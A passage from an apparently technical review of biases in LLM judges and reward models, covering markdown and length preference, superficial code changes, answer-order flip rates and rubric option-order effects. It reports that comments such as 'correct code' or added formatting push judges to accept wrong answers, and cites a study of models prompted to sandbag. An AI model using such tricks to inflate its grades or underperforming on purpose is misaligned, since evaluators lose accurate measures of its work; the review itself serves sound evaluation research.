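Guessing would score 50%, and 13 of the 20 best models scored less than that on the hard pairs. A model can recognize correct answers and still score this low if it gives more weight to style. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for correctness and 0.5 for each step up in style. It ranks every same-style pair correctly, so its normal score is 100%, but a correct concise answer loses to an incorrect detailed one by at least 0.2, so its hard score is 0%. Skywork-Reward, the best model overall, came closest to this pattern in mathematics and code, where its hard scores were 28.4% and 30.7%. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it favors shorter or plainer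 answers.

The hard score mixes the effects of markdown and length, because two of its three cells compare a concise answer with a detailed one. Length alone can determine the result of such a comparison. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a wrong version with an extra clause at the end.

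Even the third cell, which compares correct plain text with incorrect markdown, doesn't isolate the effect of formatting. GPT-4o was told to remove the markdown without changing the content, but the correct safety answers averaged 385 tokens in markdown and 172 in plain text. Removing the markup probably doesn't explain so large a difference. The code answers come closest to a fair comparison, with 628 tokens for the correct plain version and 658 for the incorrect markdown one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a later study of how to debias reward models, treats a high easy score with a low hard score as a sign that a model relies on length or markdown, but the three scores can't distinguish between the two.

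A higher score on the hard pairs doesn't guarantee a weaker preference for any particular format. OffsetBias-RM scored about seven points higher than FsfairX on those pairs, but it had a stronger preference for lists in Zhang and colleagues' test.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges as well as reward models. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers that people had ranked, with the worse answer at most twice as long as the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair, removing attractive formatting from the better answer and adding it to the worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether the better answer was still better, and 304 of 500 pairs passed. The measure is the share of a grader's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

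| Type of grader | Number | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General LLM with a judging prompt | 7 | 12.2% (Kimi-K2-Instruct) | 42.2% (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) |
| LLM trained to judge | 4 | 35.9% (JudgeLM-7B) | 61.9% (Auto-J-13B) |
| Reward model | 7 | 20.4% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | 50.2% (GRM-Llama3-8B) |

Strong general models did best, but formatting still changed a substantial share of their verdicts. It changed 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, more than any of the other 11 biases in the benchmark and about twice as many as length did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the verdict protects a judge against bias in general, but the evidence is weaker for formatting, because the least affected model was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which is not among the reasoning models they name. Training data seem to matter for reward models. Formatting changed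 46.8% of correct verdicts for an older Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, but 20.4% for its successor, which was trained on a larger and more carefully selected set of preferences.

The rewriting may have changed more than the formatting. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the wrong answer gains bold type and a heading, but also the words "After careful calculation", which might persuade a judge even without markup. Some of the LLM judges' changed verdicts may also be random, because the measure doesn't subtract how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers stay the same. Randomness can't explain the reward models' changes, since a reward model normally gives the same text the same score.

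The filtering, on the other hand, may have made the figures too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the filtering, and it had the strongest preference for markdown of Soumik's five judges. It may have removed pairs in which formatting affected its verdict, leaving those with a more obvious difference in quality.

### Superficial changes to program code

Code allows a stricter test, because a tester can change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges whether programs solved a given task. They used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem, and made six kinds of change that didn't affect the programs' behavior.

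Comments had the largest effects. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. The comment "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%, and the share of incorrect ones from 16.5% to 41.9%. Such comments make claims about the program, so these results reflect the effect of false information more than the effect of presentation.

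Renaming variables is closer to a pure change of presentation. When Moon and colleagues replaced every variable name in the Python programs with 24 random letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate rose from 79.7% to 84.3% for correct programs and from 36.5% to 48.2% for incorrect ones. Random two-letter names also raised acceptance, and longer names raised it more. People would probably find such programs harder to read, so readability does not explain the increase.

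Moon and colleagues made programs look more complex by adding unused functions. Adding one function had no consistent effect across judges and programming languages. With eight added, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of the correct Python programs and 53.4% of the incorrect ones. But these programs were also several times longer, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of length and apparent complexity. They did not test indentation or other whitespace, so their results don't directly show how code layout affects scores.

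### Judges from late 2026

The newest judges tested by Soumik and by Zhou and colleagues date from 2025. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) used more recent ones, but varied the filename instead of the formatting. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave 10,944 marks to human-written documents whose filenames attributed them either to a person or to a language model. There was a penalty for the language-model label, but it was not uniform across the models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average preferred documents with that label. Something irrelevant to a text's quality can evidently still affect the grade a recent model gives it. This doesn't show that these models favor markdown, so a developer who wants to use one as a grader has to measure that preference directly.

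*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a formatting test for mathematics that would suit such models. A language model is told to rewrite a solution in textbook style, with typeset formulas and labeled steps, while keeping the same steps and any errors. A wrong solution should therefore still be wrong after the rewrite. A better grade for a correct solution would be harder to interpret, because the labels could make the reasoning easier to follow.

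### Is a preference for formatting an error?

If a grader is meant to predict which answer people will prefer, giving extra credit for formatting may make it more accurate. Soumik's results by topic fit this view, since all five judges favored markdown least in creative writing, where headings and bullets add little.

Zhang and colleagues compared how often each formatting pattern occurs in the responses people preferred and in those they rejected. In 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two models, the preferred responses contained bold type and lists more often than the rejected ones. GPT-4 showed the same tendencies, usually more strongly, in 169,927 comparisons from AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark. It also favored emojis and links, a preference they did not find in people.

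But these figures don't show that the voters wanted the formatting. The responses they preferred were also 20% longer on average (192 words against 160), and a longer response has more room for lists. A better model may also write better answers and use more bold type, which would make bold type more common among the winners even if no voter cared about it. Separating these influences requires a regression on style features or an experiment with matched pairs.

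The comparison between people and GPT-4 is also indirect, because they judged different answers. The responses GPT-4 preferred were 36% longer than those it rejected in AlpacaEval, but only 13% longer in UltraFeedback, another data set it labeled. The figure for human voters was 20%. GPT-4's format biases were also weaker in UltraFeedback, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because it rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately there. Whether GPT-4 favors formatting more than people do may therefore depend on the criteria in the grading prompt.

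Soumik's comparison with human annotators avoids these problems, because people and judges saw the same 30 matched pairs. The two annotators chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts, while the judges' rates were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4, 73% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik concludes that the first four are biased and that GPT-4o roughly matches human preferences.

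Two annotators are too few for a conclusion about human taste. Soumik's 13-point margin of error treats their 60 verdicts as independent and applies only to those two people. One chose markdown 19 times out of 30 and the other 15 times, and a 95% interval for readers in general, calculated from those two rates, would cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. Soumik was also one of the annotators and knew the purpose of the test, and random slots can't hide which version is in markdown.

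The annotations are still evidence that readers don't all prefer markdown as consistently as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on these pairs. If they did, it would be extremely unlikely for two annotators to choose markdown only 19 and 15 times out of 30. The evidence is much weaker for a similar comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, because its rate differs by only about three pairs from that of the annotator who chose markdown 19 times.

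Even if the human rate of 57% were reliable, a judge's 97% wouldn't necessarily be excessive. People choose inconsistently between nearly equal options, so a judge with the same slight preference for markdown but less random variation would choose it far more often, without giving it more weight against quality. It is harder to defend Gemini 2.5 Pro never declaring a tie on the 30 pairs, although it had that option.

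Pairs in which the formatted answer is the worse one give better evidence that graders overvalue formatting. A list may make a correct answer easier to use, but it doesn't fix a wrong one. When formatting reverses a correct verdict, as it did for every grader in JudgeBiasBench, the extra credit exceeds any benefit to the reader. People may well make the same mistake, but a developer who wants to measure correctness has no reason to want a grader that copies it. The graders also can't all be matching readers' tastes, since on the same list pairs ArmoRM had no preference and the pairwise model chose the list 93.5% of the time.

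Formatting therefore deserves some credit when the score is meant to predict what users will like, and none when it is meant to measure correctness alone. How much users value formatting is still unknown. To find out, researchers would need to show the same pairs of answers to people and to judges, including pairs in which the plain answer is better. If the share of pairs in which a reader prefers the formatted answer varied between readers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 50 readers who each compared the same 30 pairs would be enough to estimate the average share for those pairs to within 5 points.

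## How the order of two answers shifts a pairwise verdict

A pairwise judge should prefer the same answer after the tester swaps the order of the two. Many judges don't, and researchers measure this failure in two ways that are easy to confuse.

### Position bias and flip rate

Position bias is a net preference for one slot, while the flip rate measures how often the preferred answer changes after a swap. Suppose a judge compares answers A and B to eight questions, once in each order:

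| Question | Preferred answer when A comes first | Preferred answer when B comes first | Slots chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | first, second |
| 2 | A | A | first, second |
| 3 | B | B | second, first |
| 4 | B | B | second, first |
| 5 | A | B | first, first |
| 6 | A | B | first, first |
| 7 | B | A | second, second |
| 8 | B | A | second, second |

The judge chose the first slot in 8 of its 16 verdicts, so it showed no overall bias toward either slot. But its preferred answer changed with the order on four of the eight questions, a flip rate of 50%. If it had chosen the first slot in both orders on questions 7 and 8, the flip rate would still be 50%, but first-slot verdicts would rise to 12 of 16.

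Let f be the share of pairs on which the first slot wins in both orders, and s the share on which the second slot wins in both. If there are no ties,

position bias = f − s

flip rate = f + s

Position bias can therefore never be larger than the flip rate, but it can be zero at any flip rate from 0% to 100%. The flips may cancel because the judge favors the first slot on some kinds of question and the second on others, or because it chooses almost at random between close answers. The judge's noise floor helps distinguish these explanations.

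Position bias matters most to someone who ranks systems and always puts the same one first, because always putting that system second would change its win rate by f − s. The flip rate matters more to someone who uses individual verdicts, for example as training labels for a reward model. Even if the flips cancel on average, the label on each flipped pair depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

Some researchers report how far the first slot's share of verdicts is from 50%. Without ties, that is half of f − s, so 0.19 on their scale is 0.38 on the one used here.

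### Early studies

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 using questions from MT-Bench, their benchmark of 80 conversations. They sampled two answers to each opening question from the same model, GPT-3.5, so the answers were usually close in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the verdicts that changed favored the answer shown first. Claude-v1 also favored the name "Assistant A", so an apparent preference for a position can be partly a preference for its label.

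The same year, Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that answer order can greatly distort a comparison of two systems. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions just by choosing the order of the answers.

Shi, Ma and colleagues then studied the effect more systematically in a 2025 paper that, like Soumik's, is called *Judging the Judges*. They collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, and repeated comparisons to confirm that the changes after a swap were not just random variation. Verdicts flipped far more often when the two answers were close in quality. The length of the prompt and answers had little influence.

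We would expect this if being shown first acts like a small bonus. Suppose a judge adds half a point to whichever answer comes first. An answer that is two points better than the other wins in both orders, but if the gap is only 0.3 points, whichever answer comes first wins. The same judge could therefore have a flip rate near zero on pairs with large gaps and near 100% on pairs with small ones.

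### Conflicting results from 2026

Soumik found little position bias on identical answers (at most 0.04), but other studies from 2026 found much larger effects.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers written by five models in seven languages. The judges assessed relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie on each. The table gives the average over all 12 judges and the results for five of them. A positive bias means a preference for the answer shown first.

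| Judge | Position bias | First slot won in both orders | Second slot won in both orders | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all 12 | +0.14 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

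The average bias of +0.14 describes few of the judges well. Seven had a bias between +0.13 and +0.48, while the other five were between −0.07 and +0.01. Qwen3-32B had almost no net bias but still changed many verdicts when the answers were swapped. It kept slightly fewer verdicts than Llama 3.3 70B, which clearly favored the first slot.

On average, 35.2% of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers. In 19.2% of comparisons, the judge picked the same slot both times, which reversed the verdict. In another 16%, the judge declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. For Qwen3-32B, these changes between a tie and a win were twice as common as reversals. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each judge only once in each order, so an unknown part of the 35.2% is random variation.

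*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) used pairs that were much more alike. Both versions in a pair contained the same answer to a user's question and an ad for the same product, and differed only in where the ad appeared and slightly in its wording. Eight judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. Swapping the order of the versions changed 31.4% of the verdicts on average, and 24.4% for the most stable judge, Grok 4.1.

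These are the figures for overall preference when the advertisement had a "Sponsored" label:

| Judge | First slot's share of non-tied verdicts | Verdict changed after swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.3% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38.6% | 33.0% |
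| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 39.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick changed similar shares of their verdicts. Gemini strongly favored the second slot, and that preference could account for most of its changes. Llama favored the first slot only slightly, so most of its changes must have canceled each other out. GPT-5.4 had no detectable preference for either slot, yet it changed 13.1% of its verdicts here and 23.3% when the advertisement had no label. It almost never declared a tie on this question, so nearly all of these changes reversed the winner.

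The human annotators in the same study, who saw the versions in random order, chose the left one in about 51% of non-tied judgments. As a group, they therefore had almost no position bias on these pairs. How often an individual annotator would have changed their choice after a swap is unknown.

The most extreme result comes from Zhang, Meng and colleagues (October 2026), in *BayesJudge*. They propose a statistical method that combines human and machine verdicts and estimates each judge's position bias. To test it, they had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of news article summaries in both orders. The judges replied with a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

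| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | First slot won in both orders | Second slot won in both orders | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on only one, so its verdicts on this task contain very little information about which summary is better. DeepSeek V4 Flash split 68 to 38 between the slots, which would be unlikely if it had no preference (p ≈ 0.004 in a simple sign test), though Zhang, Meng and colleagues describe it as effectively unaffected by position because the plausible range for its estimated bias included zero. Whether or not it prefers a slot, its verdict changed on 142 pairs.

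Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, tested whether a file about a famous expert changes how an AI agent works. Four more recent judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, compared the agent's answers in both orders, and their two verdicts often contradicted each other. Kassis treated the pairwise verdicts as secondary evidence, partly for this reason and partly because the test could detect only large preferences. On the engineering tasks with a fixed list of planted problems, the agent found 94% to 97% of the problems with or without a file, so many of these answers were probably close in quality.

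### How much the design explains

Several judges appear in more than one study, so we can compare how the same model behaves in different tests. In *Reliability without Validity*, a large comparison from June, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured flip rates on MT-Bench, where the pairs come with human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows their results for three judges beside the overall-preference results from the advertising study.

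| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Advertisement, labeled | Advertisement, unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 24.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 13.1% | 23.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts at least six times as often on the advertising pairs as on MT-Bench. Model size and training can't explain the difference, because the same models judged both sets. The prompts differed, but the main reason is probably that a judge has very little basis for choosing between two versions of one answer. GPT-5.4's rate differed much less between the tests, so the most stable judge on one task may not be the most stable on another.

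**Closeness.** Answer order affects a verdict more when the judge can't detect much difference in quality between the answers, even if a clear difference exists. JudgeBench pairs have a right and a wrong answer, so an expert might find them easy, but flip rates were higher there than on MT-Bench for 13 of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on both. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. Leaving out ties, both chose the correct answer only about two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were right about 96% of the time, had lower flip rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

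The kind of question also affects how often swapping the order changes the verdict. When Ai and colleagues asked in which version the labeled advertisement was easier to notice, an average of 22% of verdicts changed after a swap. When they asked which advertisement the judge would be more likely to click on, the average was 42%, and GPT-5.4 changed more than half of its verdicts.

A tie is the obvious verdict on two identical answers, but a judge can find many reasons to prefer either of two different answers, even when they are equally good. This may be why Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of at most 0.04 in Soumik's test and +0.19 on the answers in *PRIMEAPE*.

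Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem, partly because judges seldom declare them. *LLMAdBench* instructed judges to declare a tie whenever they were uncertain, but on overall preference none did so in more than 4.4% of cases. More ties also don't always mean fewer changed verdicts. On whether the advertisement made the rest of the answer less useful, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a tie on 91% of the unlabeled pairs and changed only 12% of its verdicts. On the same question, Grok 4.1 declared a tie on about half of the labeled pairs but changed 25% of its verdicts, compared with 18% on overall preference, where it rarely declared ties. Ties help if a judge declares them in both orders. Ties declared in only one order turn some reversals into smaller changes and may add new changes.

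**Size.** Smaller models tend to be more affected by answer order, but not always. In *PRIMEAPE*, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of +0.30 and kept 44% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with +0.24 and 55% for the 70B version. Norman and colleagues found a far larger bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash than in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a smaller one in GPT-5.4 mini than in GPT-5.4. Very small judges also often fail to produce a readable verdict. Phi-4-mini gave readable verdicts in both orders for only 55% of the *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, and its bias of +0.23 is based only on those.

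A judge's position bias can change with the task and reply format, so developers cannot look up a fixed value for a model and subtract it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the worst judge on news summaries, but Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench it chose the first answer at a rate only 0.041 away from one half, with a flip rate of 12.3%. GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer in *PRIMEAPE* and the second on the summaries.

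The one-letter reply may have contributed to Haiku's result, since it left no room to compare the summaries before answering. The judges in *Reliability without Validity* gave written reasons with their verdicts. But the two studies also differ in task, prompt and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The other studies can't isolate it either, because the judges in *PRIMEAPE*'s swap test were asked for verdicts without explanations, the advertising prompt forbade step-by-step analysis, and Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it. A useful experiment would show the same pairs to the same judge with reasoning on and off.

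Position and label are also hard to separate in the summary test. The second summary is always labeled "B", so a judge that tends to write "B" would look exactly like one that prefers whatever it reads last. Labeling the first summary "B" in half of the comparisons would show which tendency the judge has.

### Repeatable verdicts can still depend on order

Many developers check a judge by running it several times on the same input. Norman and colleagues tested how informative this check is. Their study covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. For 17 judges, they ran each comparison three to five times in both orders, with the temperature at zero and without reusing stored replies. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement between runs for chance and equals 1 when the runs agree perfectly.

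| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Repeatability, JudgeBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |
| Average of 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% |

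Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, but it had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench and the third-lowest chance-corrected agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench. A repeatable judge can still be inaccurate or sensitive to order. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, because every repeat keeps the same answer first.

Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the first slot's share of wins, and report 0.192 for Qwen, the highest of the 21 judges. This figure is difficult to interpret because, if Qwen had picked a winner every time, it would require a flip rate of at least 38.4%, twice the 18.9% they report on the same benchmark. The figures for eight other judges have the same problem. The likely cause is ties, which MT-Bench allows but the formula doesn't include. If a tie counted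 as the first slot not winning, a judge with no preference for either slot would also score 0.192 by declaring a tie 38.4% of the time.

The flip rate gives firmer evidence that order affects Qwen's verdicts. On average, 99.5% of its runs on MT-Bench matched the majority verdict for their item, so two runs in the same order disagreed at most about 1% of the time. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of the verdicts, far too many for random variation to explain. MiniMax M2.7 had almost the same flip rate, but two of its runs in the same order may have disagreed up to 11% of the time, so noise could account for much of its flip rate.

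Repeatability measures how much a judge's verdicts vary when the same comparison is rerun, so it can't show the effect of answer order. If the new system always comes first, a repeatable judge will give the same distorted win rate in every run. If all of Qwen's verdict flips favored the same position, a system's win rate could differ between the two orders by as much as 19 points on MT-Bench and 37 points on JudgeBench.

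Norman and colleagues recommend that developers also check that position bias is below 0.10 whenever repeatability is above 0.95. This check would flag Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o mini would pass, with a repeatability of 0.959 and a bias of 0.047 on MT-Bench, even though its verdict changed on 38% of the JudgeBench pairs. A developer also needs the flip rate, measured on pairs about as close as those the judge will decide.

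## How the order of criteria and score options shifts a rubric grade

A rubric grader has no rival answer to compare, but its prompt usually contains a list of possible scores, and the judge has to pick one:

```
Score 1: Most claims in the summary are false.
Score 2: Several claims are false.
Score 3: One important claim is false.
Score 4: Only a minor detail is wrong.
Score 5: Every claim is correct.
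```

Choosing a score from a rubric is a multiple-choice question. Language models that take ordinary multiple-choice tests often prefer certain positions regardless of what the options say. *SCOPE* (2025) and other work on these tests call this selection bias. Listing the rubric's scores from 5 to 1 would leave every description unchanged, so it should not change the grade.

### Separating a favorite score from a favorite line

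When a rubric lists its scores in the usual order, from 1 to 5, the score 5 is on the last line. If a judge gives many 5s, the responses may be good, but the judge may also favor the number 5 or the last line. Judges favor some numbers over others. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated summaries from 1 to 100. They gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92 and almost never went below 60.

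Moving the scores around separates the two preferences. Suppose judge A always gives a 5 and judge B always picks the last line:

| Scores from top to bottom | A's score | A's line | B's score | B's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | fifth | 5 | fifth |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 5 | fourth | 1 | fifth |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 5 | third | 2 | fifth |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 5 | second | 3 | fifth |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | first | 4 | fifth |

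Judges A and B look identical in the first order. Across all five orders, A picks each line 20% of the time, while B always picks the fifth line and gives an average score of 3. In this balanced set, each score appears once on each line, so a judge that ignores order will pick each line 20% of the time, however generous or strict it is.

Real judges are less extreme. Suppose a response deserves a 4, and the judge gives it a 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks the last line. Over the five orders, it picks the last line 36% of the time and each of the others 16%. Its average score is 4.2 in the usual order, where 5 is last, and 3.8 over the balanced set. Averaging over orders replaces a bias toward 5 with a bias toward the middle of the scale, which is easier to defend but still doesn't give the correct score.

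Ordinary multiple-choice tests, like pairwise tests with fixed labels, can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for its position. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), which tested models told to underperform, had this limitation. In a rubric, each number moves with its description, so balanced orders do isolate the effect of position. Human ratings are still needed to tell whether a judge that often gives 5s is too lenient.

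### A test of six judges

In February 2026, researchers published a large test of this kind, with about 2.1 million judge calls. The judges were two sizes each of GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, all with freely available weights. They scored chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, news summaries from SummEval and short stories from HANNA. For the five-point scale, the researchers used ten orders in which every score appeared equally often on every line, and tested whether the judges chose each line 20% of the time.

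GPT-OSS-20B favored the first score option listed, while Gemma-3-27B favored the last. When the scores are listed from 1 to 5, these biases lower GPT-OSS-20B's grades and raise Gemma's, so part of any difference between the two judges' grades may come from the order of the list.

The table gives the strength of the bias as Cramér's V, which is 0 if the judge picks all lines equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one.

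| Options | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.035 | 0.168 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 9 | 0.220 | 0.036 | 0.158 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.022 |

With five options, a V of 0.114 means that one line gets about 29% of the choices if the other four share the rest equally. The researchers conclude that three- and five-point scales are the least biased. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, since its bias was about twice as strong with five options as with any other number. The figures for nine options come from only two of the four datasets, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

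The researchers also fitted a model in which the probability that a judge gives response i the score ℓ, printed on line s, is proportional to

exp(γ_iℓ + β_ℓ + α_s)

Here γ is how well the score fits the response, β is the judge's general preference for that score, and α is the bonus for the line. The data ruled out a bonus of zero in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The standard deviation of α across lines was 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B, so for Gemma a line one standard deviation above the average has about twice the odds of being chosen as an average line. Gemma's overall shares are less uneven than that, presumably because most verdicts depend on the response, and the bonus matters only when two scores are close.

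Even a weak average bias can change which response ranks first. The researchers ranked four responses to each prompt, once with scores from a single fixed order and once with scores averaged over the balanced orders. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because a single order gives mostly whole-number scores, which tie more often than averages over ten orders.

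### The order of the criteria

The order of criteria also affects scores when a judge grades several in one reply. The same researchers varied the order of HANNA's six criteria and SummEval's four. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's position. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored stories on engagement 0.52 points above its overall average for that criterion when engagement was listed first, and 0.25 points below when it was listed fourth.

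These gaps can't be compared directly with the effect of option order because the prompt for several criteria ruled out explanations and the prompt for a single criterion required written feedback before the score.

One likely cause is that a language model writes from left to right, so each new score depends partly on the scores already written. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the coherence of a summary and then its factual consistency in the same reply. The two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The researchers didn't report the correlation for separate replies, so some of that correlation may reflect one overall impression of each summary. In a second, more direct experiment, GPT-3.5's coherence ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.400 when coherence came first among four criteria, and at 0.368 when it came last.

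Human graders have a similar problem called the halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with two human raters on each of two sets of student essays, and no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected human.

### Reversed lists, other labels and reference answers

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested several other changes to the rubric, one at a time, against a baseline that listed the scores from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings.

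| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Scrambled | Letters E to A | Roman numerals | Top-scoring reference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

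Most changes were small. Reversing the list changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, including those that stayed the same. The researchers set the temperature to zero but did not rerun the baseline, so an unknown part of each figure is noise.

Changing the order can improve a judge's agreement with human ratings. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the reversed list and to 0.595 with the scrambled one. Scrambling improved GPT-4o's correlations on three of the four benchmarks, although Li, Dou and colleagues advise against it because they think it harms every judge. Their advice fits the smaller Qwen3-8B better, because its correlation fell on all four.

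No set of labels suited every judge. Letter grades improved DeepSeek-V3's rank correlations on all four benchmarks and lowered Mistral Small's on three. Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on MT-Bench, yet its agreement with the reference scores from GPT-4.1 rose slightly. Changing the numerical range can also move the average score. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded eight models on several numerical scales. After conversion to a common 100-point scale, two of the ranges gave averages on Arena-Hard more than nine points below those from a 1-to-5 scale. The ranking of the eight models stayed the same, so the choice of range matters most when comparing scores from different scales or setting a fixed pass mark.

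The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a reference answer, which differs from the other changes because it gives the judge new information. A reference with the top score of 5 brought the judges' scores closer to the human ratings than references with lower scores did. References with scores from 1 to 4 moved the scores from DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges toward the score shown. But each of those references was a different text written to fit its score, so the shift may come from the text as well as the score. Attaching different scores to the same reference would separate the two effects.

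### What averaging over orders fixes

Scores from ten balanced orders correlate better with human ratings than scores from a single reading in one fixed order. The February 2026 paper measured how much of that improvement a procedure that needs less compute could achieve.

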